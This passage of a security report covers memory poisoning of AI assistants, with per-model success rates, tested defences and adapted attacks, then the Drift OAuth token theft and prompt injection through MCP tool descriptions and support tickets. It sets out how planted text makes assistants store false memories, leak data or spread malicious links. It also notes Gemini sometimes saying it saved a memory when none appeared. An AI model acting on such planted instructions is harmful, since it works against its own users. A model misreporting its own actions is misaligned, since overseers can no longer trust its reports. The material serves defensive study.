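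The receiving service could filter the list as well. Claude focuses on work topics, so it might drop a recipe site or a health service, but probably not the sales platform, event planner or security vendor in Microsoft's examples. A service could also search imports for phrases such as "trusted source". It should ask the user to confirm each match before deleting it, because some would be genuine preferences. Neither Anthropic nor Google describes such a check.

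If the entry gets through, its effect may differ between models. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) tested a related technique that doesn't involve memory, planting text in product reviews. Models ranked wireless earbuds after reading 40 documents, and one of the four about a little-known brand contained a hidden instruction to promote it. The instruction raised the share of trials in which GPT-4o-mini put the brand's earbuds in its top two from 17% to 40%. The share fell from 54% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Paeng attributes the drop to safety training that makes the Claude models treat the instruction as a violation and penalise the whole brand.

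A company that plants a memory in ChatGPT might therefore hurt itself when the user moves to Claude. That seems unlikely for the financial blog, because by then the entry no longer looks like an instruction. When Paeng replaced the hidden command with ordinary-looking persuasion, such as a false claim to be ranked first, Sonnet's figure rose to 70%. A note that the user trusts a certain blog is probably closer to such persuasion than to a hidden command.

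A planted memory is also harder to remove after the move. If the user deletes the entry from ChatGPT, the copy in Claude or Gemini stays, because copy and paste leaves no link between the two. Employers also have trouble finding planted memories that someone imports from a personal chatbot into a work account. Microsoft's queries cover at most 30 days of the organisation's own messages and clicks, and the employee may have pressed the button at home a year earlier.

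## An experiment with false memories that act in later conversations

Microsoft found that companies try to plant memories, but its searches didn't show what an assistant does with a planted memory weeks later. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Hidden in Memory*, using six models current in May 2026. They call the attack *sleeper memory poisoning* because the false memory has no effect until a later conversation involves its subject.

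### What the attacker could do

The attacker in the experiment could alter one document, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. The attacker could not see the user's memories or the assistant's standing instructions, and took no part in later conversations. The user gave the document to an assistant and asked an ordinary question about it. The document contained text meant to make the assistant save a false statement about the user. The researchers then looked for effects in a new conversation that did not include the document.

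The experiment used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory to plant. The documents included news articles, court rulings, emails, computer code and patents. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, for example that the user owed $47,000 on credit cards. In the other 200, it was about how an agent should do its work, for example by sending backups to a storage address that the attacker controlled.

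The researchers used one template for every pair and changed only the false memory. A language model wrote candidate templates and revised them after each failure. The researchers tried the 30 best on two older Claude models and kept the most successful one. It worked best on OpenAI's models, even though none of them were used to design it, so an attacker doesn't need access to the assistant they are targeting. The researchers also reworded the false memories to resemble questions the user might later ask, because memory software often searches by similarity of meaning.

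The experiment tested two ways of writing memory. In the first, the model that talks to the user also decides what to save, as in ChatGPT. In the second, a separate model called a memory manager extracts facts from the conversation afterwards, as in Mem0, a popular memory package. The manager saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so it could save the false statement only if the answer included it.

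### Storing, retrieving and using a false memory

The attack has three stages, and the researchers measured a success rate for each:

- *Injection*: the assistant stores a memory with the meaning the attacker intended.
- *Retrieval*: in a later conversation, the memory software selects that memory and puts it in the model's context.
- *Use*: the model's answer or action reflects the memory.

The attack works only if the assistant stores the false memory, the software later retrieves it into the model's context, and the model uses it. The retrieval rate is the share of stored memories that are retrieved, and the use rate is the share of retrieved memories that are used, so multiplying the storage, retrieval and use rates gives the chance that the whole attack works.

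The injection rates in the table are for models that write their own memory. Each use rate comes from 100 conversations or tasks in which the false memory was already in context.

| Model | Injection, conversational memories | Use, related / unrelated question | Injection, agent-action memories | Use, related / unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% / 0% | 97.0% | 83% / 14% |
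| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% / 0% | 91.5% | 79% / 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% / 2% | 6.5% | 60% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% / 5% | 67.0% | 89% / 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% / 5% | 81.0% | 82% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% / 6% | 88.5% | 80% / 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted injection best, especially for agent actions. When it didn't save the false memory, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction, which gives the user a chance to discard the file. The other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the attempt. Separate memory managers stored fewer false memories for every model. For example, they stored 75.0% of the conversational ones with GPT-5.5 and 13.6% with Claude.

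A false memory rarely affects an unrelated conversation. In the main test, the model that chose relevant memories selected the false conversational memories for 90% to 95% of related questions and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. Even when a false memory is in context during an unrelated conversation, the assistant seldom uses it. Someone whose assistant holds a false note about their favourite refrigerator brand will therefore see nothing odd until they ask about kitchen appliances, so months of normal behaviour don't show that a memory store is free of false memories.

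Some memory software filters less. The researchers describe ChatGPT as putting every stored memory in context. A similarity search over 40 to 60 memories returned the false agent-action memory at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. In such systems, only the model's judgement can prevent a stored memory from being used.

That judgement is weakest when the false memory looks like helpful background. Models often treated invented health conditions or money troubles as real and adjusted their advice to fit. Memories designed to leak data were among the hardest to plant, but once planted, every model acted on at least 44% of them across related and unrelated tasks combined. The models seem to screen memories more strictly when saving them than when acting on them.

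The use rates depend on what counts as use. A language model scored the conversations and counted even one mild trace of the false memory as use. For GPT-5.5, 37 of the 54 affected conversations showed a stronger influence. The model's grades agreed fairly well with those of human raters. Scoring agent actions was more clear-cut, and a check of 80 verdicts found two errors.

### How often the whole attack works

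For GPT-5.5 and a related question, the chance that a conversational attack works from start to finish is

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50,

where 0.92 is the retrieval rate. This is only an estimate, because the rates come from separate samples. The researchers measured injection on 500 pairs. For the later stages, they used a smaller set of false memories that they had obtained by asking the models directly to save them. Otherwise, Claude would have stored too few agent-action memories to test.

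In an appendix, Pulipaka and colleagues followed the same memories through all three stages. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in all 100 related cases, the software retrieved 95 of them, and 58 influenced the answer. That 58% is somewhat higher than the estimate, but with 100 cases the difference could be due to chance.

The coupled rates for the other models were 41% for GPT-5.4, 52% for Claude, 69% for Kimi and about 74% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false memory, but Claude's rate was higher because it used the ones it stored more often. The appendix has no coupled rate for DeepSeek, but multiplying DeepSeek's separate rates gives about 78%.

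For agent actions, the coupled rates were 60% to 66% for four of the models and 3% for Claude. When the later conversation or task was unrelated, no model exceeded 1% for conversational memories or 5% for agent actions. There is some doubt about the agent figures because GPT-5.4 stored about 80% of the agent-action memories in the coupled test but 97% in the main one, though both tests seem to have used the same 200 false memories. The reason for the gap is unclear.

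The researchers also tried the attack on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked on each model in the laboratory, so these numbers don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. They show that the laboratory versions were close enough to the real products for most successful attacks to work there too. Gemini sometimes said it had saved a memory when none was visible in the account.

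### The same text in different software

For people who switch services, the most important result concerns the software around the model. The researchers ran each of three models with an OpenAI-style, an Anthropic-style and a Google-style setup. Each setup included the standing instructions, the memory tool, the place where stored memories appear and the format in which the model receives a document. The researchers used the same attack and the same 100 pairs of documents and false memories for every combination of model and setup.

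| Model | OpenAI-style setup | Anthropic-style setup | Google-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in its own company's setup and almost none in the other two. The document format may be one cause. The OpenAI-style setup inserts a document as plain text with no visible border, while Anthropic's puts it inside labelled tags and Google's in a structured record with the file name. The attack works partly by making it look as if the document has ended and the user is speaking again, which should be easier without a border. However, the setups differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the format.

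The low numbers don't prove that the other two setups are safe either. The template's wording happens to match the name of OpenAI's memory tool, and a template written for Claude or Gemini might work better on those setups. The researchers also had to reconstruct the setups, largely from leaked prompts. They found no memory tool in the Gemini prompts, so they added a simple one.

Some of Claude's resistance comes from the model itself. In the OpenAI-style setup, Claude stored 98% of the conversational memories but only 56% of the agent-action memories, while GPT-5.5 stored 94% of the agent-action memories and Gemini stored 100%.

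The share of false memories stored also depended on the memory manager. When the researchers gave five managers the same conversations, the share ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model. In 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack, OpenClaw stored the false memory 34% of the time on average and Hermes 67%. On OpenClaw, 17% of the stored memories influenced a later session, compared with 65% on Hermes. With each kind of attack weighted equally, the whole attack worked about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

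Dash and colleagues explain that Hermes saves memories more freely and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the agent searches for them. The experiment used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the exact rates may not hold for other models.

Text that did no harm in one service may therefore do harm in another. A move could also make a planted memory harmless. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test transfers between services, so both points are inferences from how well the same attack worked in different setups.

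### What the experiment implies for imports

One preparatory step in the study resembles an import more closely than the attack does. To obtain realistic memories for the later stages, the researchers directly told each model to save the false statements, as a user might. Claude saved 93% of the conversational statements and 56.5% of the agent-action ones. When the same kinds of statement arrived through a document, it saved 64.2% and 6.5%. On direct request, GPT-5.5 saved 98% and 95.5%, and Gemini saved 100% and 99%.

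A user who pastes in a memory list also asks the assistant directly to save it. Much of Claude's protection in the experiment came from its caution about instructions in documents, which probably helps less when the user supplies the text. The later stages of the experiment would then matter more. They began with a false memory already stored, which is also the situation of a user who has just imported one.

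The experiment doesn't exactly replicate a real import. The researchers asked the models to save one statement at a time, whereas an import may contain dozens, and Anthropic and Google may process imported lists differently from ordinary requests. A long list could make a bad entry harder for the model to detect, or a company's import software could filter it out.

### Warnings, markers and scanners

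The researchers tested four defences that change only the text the model receives. The simplest was a short warning in the standing instructions, telling the model not to update memory from outside documents unless the user confirms the update. The second used an automated method called GEPA to rewrite the warning repeatedly, based on which attacks got through. The third marked where the untrusted document began and ended and added a reminder after it. The fourth combined these markers with the simple warning.

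To adapt the attack, the researchers then reran their template search with the defences on. Each cell in the table gives the share of conversational memories stored under the original attack, then the share under the adapted one.

| Model | Simple warning | Tuned warning | Markers | Markers and simple warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
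| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The simple warning cut Gemini's rate from 88.6% to zero but hardly affected GPT-5.4. The tuned warning stopped nearly all the original attacks, but the adapted attack raised Kimi's rate from 6.2% to 64.6% and DeepSeek's from 0.4% to 25.2%. The adapted attack did worse than the original in several cells, so stronger attacks are possible.

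With the markers in place, Kimi stored only 3% of the conversational memories when the adapted text was at the end of the document. In a smaller test, moving the same text into the body raised this to between 53% and 61%. An attacker can choose where to put the text, so the markers protect Kimi much less than the table suggests.

These defences would probably not stop a bad import. Both versions of the warning let the model save whatever the user asks it to, and in a check with 70 legitimate requests, the models saved at least 98.6% of them. That is right for an ordinary request, but a user who imports a memory list is also asking the model to save it. The markers could help if the receiving service put them around imported text, although the service would still need a way to keep the user's genuine preferences.

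A scanner reads the document before the assistant does and removes anything suspicious. The best one that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, based on the open model Gemma-4-26B, flagged nearly every poisoned document and no clean ones. In at least 95% of cases, it also located the planted text closely enough to cut it out. However, the planted text came from 20 templates, all of them overt instructions, and the researchers did not try to design text that would get past the scanner. They also trained classifiers on the internal activity of open models, which separated poisoned documents from clean ones well. A service could run such a check on its own models, but an outside company usually couldn't.

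Detectors catch far fewer attacks when the planted text contains no instruction. Dash and colleagues tested existing tools for detecting prompt injection, and the best caught 68% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of the attacks with conspicuous signs such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve the overall result. The false email address for a user's accountant is an example of an ordinary-looking fact.

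Some assistants are more likely than others to store such a fact without being told to. In a wording test by Pulipaka and colleagues, direct requests to save worked over 90% of the time on GPT-5.4 and Kimi, while soft hints worked less than 10% of the time. Dash and colleagues found that plausible false facts got into memory in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. If a user's old documents or chats move to an agent that saves more freely, it could therefore store planted facts that the previous agent did not.

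An attacker can also spread an attack across several memory entries. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 644 tests for attacks that unfold over many steps, including memory poisoning. In one example, an email, a code comment and a product page each plant a harmless-looking note about how the user shares files. Together, the notes make a later leak of private data look like the user's normal practice. Jiang and colleagues report that defences built for single exchanges don't reliably stop long-running attacks. Someone who checks an exported memory list line by line could approve every note.

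Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test whether users can catch false memories by reviewing, correcting or deleting them, although people who import memories now depend largely on such checks. They also did not test defences based on provenance. Their results are specific to the models and software of spring 2026, and later versions may be more or less vulnerable.

### Spread to other people and agents

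A poisoned agent can also send harmful material to others. Of the 200 agent-action memories in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, 45 were meant to make the agent do this, for example by putting a malicious link in a company announcement. Once the memory was stored, Claude performed or attempted the action in 27% of these cases and Gemini in 47%, with the other models in between. The researchers did not check whether a recipient's assistant would then store the material, so they measured only the first step in a possible spread from agent to agent.

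Shared memory gives a false memory a shorter route to other users, because some workplace assistants keep one memory for a whole team or chat channel, so what one member writes can affect the answers everyone else gets. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that could enter through shared memory, ordinary conversation, or a web page or document that the assistant reads. The false memory stays inactive until a trigger phrase appears. Wang and colleagues made the phrase look like a name, because memory software tends to keep names intact when it rewrites a conversation into short notes. The attack's highest success rate across their tests was 95%.

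The same technique might help a false memory survive a move between services, since the old assistant rewrites its memories for export and the new one may rewrite them again. If a departing employee's export includes notes from a shared memory, some may have come from colleagues, and the new service would treat them as facts about the person who pasted them in.

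## The theft of access tokens from the Drift chat agent

Unlike a planted memory, a stolen access token can do harm without a model acting on it. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. They used the tokens to read those companies' records in Salesforce, a cloud database for sales and customer support.

### How OAuth works

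Most connectors get their access tokens through OAuth. Suppose a woman wants her AI assistant to read her online calendar.

1. She clicks "Connect calendar" in the assistant, which sends her browser to the calendar company's own sign-in page. She types her password there, so the assistant never receives it.
2. The calendar company shows her the permissions the assistant wants, such as reading events but not changing them, and she approves.
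3. The calendar company sends a one-time code back through her browser. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token, usually proving its own identity with a secret that the calendar company issued to it earlier.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every request. The calendar company checks that the token is genuine, is still in date and covers the request, and then returns the events.
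5. The token expires, often within hours. The assistant uses a second credential, the *refresh token*, to get a new one without asking her again.
6. If she later removes the assistant in her calendar settings, the calendar company revokes its tokens and the next request fails.

She proves who she is only in the first step. Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them, like a cloakroom ticket. This is convenient because the assistant may need the calendar while she is asleep, and its requests may come from any of hundreds of servers. The calendar company therefore treats possession of the token as proof that a request comes from the application she approved, even if the sender is a thief with a copy. A strong password or a code sent to her phone doesn't help, because the company doesn't ask for either again.

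### From a code repository to customers' records

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams and has since combined with Clari. When a business connected Drift to Salesforce, Salesloft stored the resulting tokens. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated the breach, and Clari/Salesloft posted the findings on its *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices.

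Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud hosting service, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered the GitHub account or how they moved from there to AWS. Mandiant's final summary partly explains the move to AWS. The attackers used GitHub personal access tokens, which also work for whoever holds them, to search for secrets, and copied some of those they found. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that because Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, anyone who controlled the GitHub account could also get into AWS. Mandiant's summary doesn't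 explain how the attackers got the GitHub tokens.

The attackers used the Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They first counted each victim's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported the records. One query was for users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another was for up to 10,000 support cases.

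Support cases are valuable to a thief because people paste passwords and keys into them. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers mainly wanted such credentials, including AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. The attackers deleted their query jobs afterwards, but this did not erase the logs.

Victims still couldn't learn everything from the logs. In *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift*, Avalara, a tax software company that used Drift for the chat on its website, reports that the attackers' searches gave access to business contacts, support cases, sales data and billing lines, but not to attached files such as contracts. Salesforce told Avalara that it could not recreate the exact results the attackers would have seen. Avalara had advised customers not to put credentials in support cases, but it searched the cases for them anyway and had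 found none when it published the notice.

The usual figure of more than 700 victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of that many "potentially impacted" organisations. This is a count of organisations that may have been exposed, so the number that lost data could be lower.

The theft also affected systems other than Salesforce. Salesloft at first said that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

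The attackers' identity is less clear. Google tracks them as UNC6395. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the theft to the extortion group ShinyHunters, while IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) says UNC6395 and ShinyHunters are reportedly separate but may overlap.

### How the companies cut off access

The companies cut off access in several steps over about two weeks. The dates in the table come mostly from Salesloft's notices, Google's report and Salesforce's *Security Advisories*. The date when Salesforce restored the other Salesloft apps comes from Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

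| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's existing tokens for Salesforce | Administrators had to connect Drift again |
| 27 August | Salesforce | The whole connection with Drift | Administrators could no longer reconnect it |
| 28 August | Salesforce | All other Salesloft apps | Records stopped syncing until about 7 September |
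| About 28 August | Google | Drift Email's tokens and Drift's link to Google Workspace | Drift could no longer reach their email |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself | The chat agent disappeared from their websites until at least 16 September |

The first step came two days after the last theft Google had dated, so it probably prevented further theft but did little about the main theft. Letting customers reconnect may also have been premature. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so anyone who reconnected Drift on 20 August was giving new tokens to a system that Salesloft had not finished securing. Salesloft said at the time that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity.

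Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by changing its own client keys. Some customers had instead connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. These customers had to cancel each key themselves at the service that issued it.

Revoking the stolen tokens doesn't recover data that has already been copied. Cory Michal of the security firm AppOmni told IT Brew that the attackers appeared to have found other keys and tokens in customers' Salesforce records, and these keep working until each customer changes them. In October 2025, Salesforce told clients it would not pay a hacker threatening to publish stolen data, according to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025). The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026, and reports linked these to data from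 the Drift thefts.

Salesforce still had not restored its connection with Drift in February 2026. The following month, Clari + Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire the product. In its press release, the company described the decision as a move to better AI sales software and did not mention the breach.

### Why one failure exposed so many companies

Salesforce and Google both said that nobody had broken into their platforms, and the available evidence supports this. The thief used valid tokens for an application that customers had approved, so the platforms returned the data as designed. SpecterOps describes the customers as having extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without thinking of it that way. A company with excellent passwords could still have lost its data, because its security also depended on a supplier's GitHub account.

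The breach differs from a consumer moving chats from ChatGPT to Claude. The attackers stole business data through standing connections that customers had set up, whereas pasting a summary or uploading an archive gives the receiving service no access token that could be stolen. The attackers also queried Salesforce directly instead of using prompt injection, so the same tokens taken from a non-AI application would have worked as well.

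In the same month, Salesforce was requiring human confirmation before its own AI agents took actions such as resetting a password, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This kind of safeguard helps when prompt injection causes an assistant to misuse valid permissions, but a thief with a token can bypass the assistant.

The Drift breach is a closer comparison when a consumer uses a connector. An AI service that connects to its users' email, files and calendars has to keep tokens for all of them, or pay another company to keep them. If people moved their chat histories over live connections instead of by file, receiving services would also hold tokens for rival assistants. An attacker who stole those tokens could read years of private conversations from many accounts at once. This is an inference from how the tokens work, not something that happened in the Drift breach.

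### Limiting what a stolen token can do

Customers can reduce the damage from stolen tokens by giving chat agents less access. It makes sense for a website chat agent to look up or add contacts, but most probably don't need to export support cases in bulk. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* lists "overly permissive access" among the weaknesses that the breach exposed.

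Narrower access seems to have helped. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to Google accounts that someone had specifically connected, not to others at the same company. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without linking it directly to Salesforce, and said this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Narrower access is less convenient, because staff may have to move information by hand and administrators who trim permissions have to work out which ones the product needs.

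Short lifetimes for access tokens offer less protection when attackers also steal refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens after the old ones expire. The attackers took both kinds. If they had copied only access tokens that lasted an hour, they could not have continued for ten days. A thief usually needs the application's own secret to use a refresh token, and Salesloft did not specify in its notices whether the attackers had Drift's.

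A service can make refresh tokens safer by replacing them at every use and treating reuse of an old one as a sign of theft. But an application that loses its connection during a replacement may be locked out until the user approves it again.

A stronger remedy is to bind the token to one client, so that it is no longer a bearer token. The application keeps a private cryptographic key and uses it to sign each request, and the service rejects a token that arrives without the right signature. An OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works this way. Both companies have to do engineering work to support it. The application must also keep the key somewhere safer than the tokens. If Salesloft had stored both in the same part of AWS, the attackers might have taken both.

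Restricting which internet addresses requests may come from is cruder, but it would probably have worked against this attack. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the attackers, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. A customer whose Salesforce account accepted the Drift token only from Drift's addresses would presumably have blocked these queries. The customer has to update the list when the supplier moves to new servers, or the connection breaks.

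Monitoring could also have caught the attackers, since one of their tools sent the conspicuous name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" with its requests. But customers could examine Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs only if they had enabled them, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Someone also has to read the alerts, some of which will be false alarms. By July 2026, Microsoft had added near-real-time detection of suspicious OAuth activity to its Defender for Cloud Apps product, SC Media reported.

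Klue, a market intelligence company, quickly detected a later breach. On 11 June 2026, attackers got into its systems with a forgotten credential from an abandoned prototype. They added code to collect the tokens that connected Klue to customers' accounts at Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). Klue noticed the activity on 12 June, according to Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026). By the next day it had removed the code and alerted its customers.

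That was far faster than at Salesloft, where the attackers had been inside for months. Even so, staff at Huntress, a security company that used Klue, received an extortion email on 16 June. Huntress confirmed that the attackers had taken business contacts, price quotes and other sales data. Token binding might not have prevented this either, because attackers who can run code on a supplier's servers may be able to sign requests with the supplier's key. Narrow permissions would still have limited what the attackers could read.

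### Lawsuits over the stolen data

People whose data the attackers took have sued, but most of the prominent cases concern a different series of thefts from Salesforce customers in 2025, in which attackers tricked employees into giving them access. The two sets of thefts are easy to confuse because both involved Salesforce data and OAuth permissions in the same year.

Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) reported that plaintiffs blamed Salesforce for weak security around its platform and named customers such as TransUnion, Allianz Life and Farmers Insurance as co-defendants. Salesforce replied that its platform had not been compromised.

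In December 2025, the federal Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused to combine 41 of these cases into one proceeding. Its *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) explains that each breach involved a separate deception of a Salesforce customer, "not an exploit of Salesforce itself with downstream consequences". Courts would have to ask in each case which employee the attackers fooled and what precautions the company took. The same reasoning might favour combining claims over Drift, where one break-in at a supplier exposed all the victims, but the panel did not consider that question.

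The claims against Salesforce itself have gone further. A judge in the Northern District of California consolidated 13 class actions in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). In May, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the consolidated complaint. In September, a California federal judge largely denied Salesforce's request to dismiss claims over the Allianz, Farmers and TransUnion data, as Rothauser reported in *Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach* (2026). The ruling does not find Salesforce liable or decide who was responsible for the Drift thefts.

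A proposed class action in Georgia bears more directly on Drift. It names Salesloft and AppFolio, a maker of property management software, over an August 2025 breach that allegedly exposed the personal information of more than 72,000 people (Caulder, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, 2025). These people had done business with AppFolio's customers in the property industry, so most had probably never heard of Salesloft and had no chance to refuse its connection to AppFolio.

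## Live access through the Model Context Protocol and OpenClaw

The attackers in the Drift breach stole access tokens and used them directly, but an attacker can also trick an assistant into using the tokens it holds on the attacker's behalf. The more services the assistant can reach, the more such an attack can achieve. Many assistants now reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes MCP as the de facto standard and warns that its spread has outpaced its security model. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software development kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to a release post by Model Context Protocol (2026).

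### How a tool call works

MCP has three parts. The *host* is the AI application, such as a chatbot app. A *server* is a program that gives the host access to something outside it, such as a calendar, a database or a folder of files. The host runs a separate *client* for each server, and each client carries messages between the host and its server.

Suppose an employee asks his AI assistant which of his tasks are due this week, and his employer tracks tasks in a service that has an MCP server.

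1. The client asks the server what tools it offers. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs.
2. The host puts this list in the model's context along with the man's question.
3. The model picks a tool for listing tasks and fills in the dates.
4. The client sends the call to the server, with an access token if the server requires one.
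5. The server looks up the tasks and returns them, usually as text.
6. The host adds that text to the context, and the model either answers or calls another tool.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to see into one another. This limits how much data a server can collect. It gives less protection against a malicious server, because the tool descriptions in step 2 and the results in step 6 both enter the model's context, and the man wrote neither. He could read a pasted import before sending it, but a server can supply different text at every call.

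The NSA describes a demonstration of this in which researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. The two servers never had to communicate, because the model read text from both. The malicious server also showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use, so even a careful check at installation would have found nothing.

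Asking the user before each call could catch some of these attacks. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show users the inputs before sending them. But an application can follow the standard without doing either. The NSA adds that a server the user has approved can often change what it does without triggering a new approval request.

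### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate permissions on their behalf. Willison (2025) describes an example that the research group Cato CTRL demonstrated against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for handling support tickets.

An outsider who only has permission to submit tickets submits one containing instructions for an AI model. An employee then asks an AI assistant to handle the ticket. The assistant works with the employee's permissions, which also cover internal records. It follows the outsider's instructions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

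This attack passes every permission check because the request comes from the employee's assistant, and the employee is entitled to see the records. Atlassian's server cannot detect that the request originated with the outsider. One rule of thumb is that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under that rule, the assistant would have lost access to internal records when it opened the ticket. That would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the assistant from looking up anything useful for answering a genuine customer.

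Sign-in software can be a confused deputy too, even without a language model. Some MCP servers are *proxies* that stand between many AI applications and one outside service. The outside service knows the proxy by a single fixed identity, whichever application is behind the request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this. With a calendar company as the outside service, the attack would go as follows:

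1. A woman connects her assistant to her calendar through the proxy. The calendar company asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she approved the proxy.
2. The attacker registers a new application with the proxy and gives an address on the attacker's own website for replies.
3. The attacker sends the woman a link that starts a sign-in for this new application.
4. She clicks it. The calendar company sees the cookie and the proxy's familiar identity, so it skips the consent screen.
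5. The proxy receives the calendar company's approval and sends its own one-time code to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token to the proxy and reads her calendar through it.

The woman approved the proxy once, for her own assistant, and the calendar company treated this as approval for every application behind the proxy.

The remedy is separate consent for each application. Before contacting the calendar company, the proxy must display its own page showing the application's name, the permissions it wants and the address where the tokens will go. The proxy must also record each user's approval of each application separately. In step 4, the woman would then see that an application she had never heard of wanted her calendar. She could still click "Allow", especially if the attacker had picked a reassuring name, so the address is more useful to check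 than the name.

The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, also discourages the open registration that the attacker used in step 2. Applications should instead identify themselves with the web address of a document that describes them. Open registration still works for compatibility, and proxies that support it remain vulnerable to the attack if they skip the consent page.

### Why a server must not pass tokens on

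The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires that servers accept only tokens meant for them and states that they must not "accept or transit any other tokens". This rules out the simplest way to build the calendar connection, in which the assistant would give the MCP server a calendar token to forward to the calendar company.

One reason is that an attacker who breaks into one service can steal a token and use it at any other service that accepts it. Forwarding also means the calendar company's logs may attribute a request to the wrong party, which makes it harder to investigate an incident. Controls such as limits on the number of requests can fail for the same reason.

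The server therefore needs its own token for the calendar company, and the assistant needs a different token for the server. When the assistant's client requests its token, it has to name the server the token is for. If the sign-in service supports this feature, it can then issue a token that is valid only for that server.

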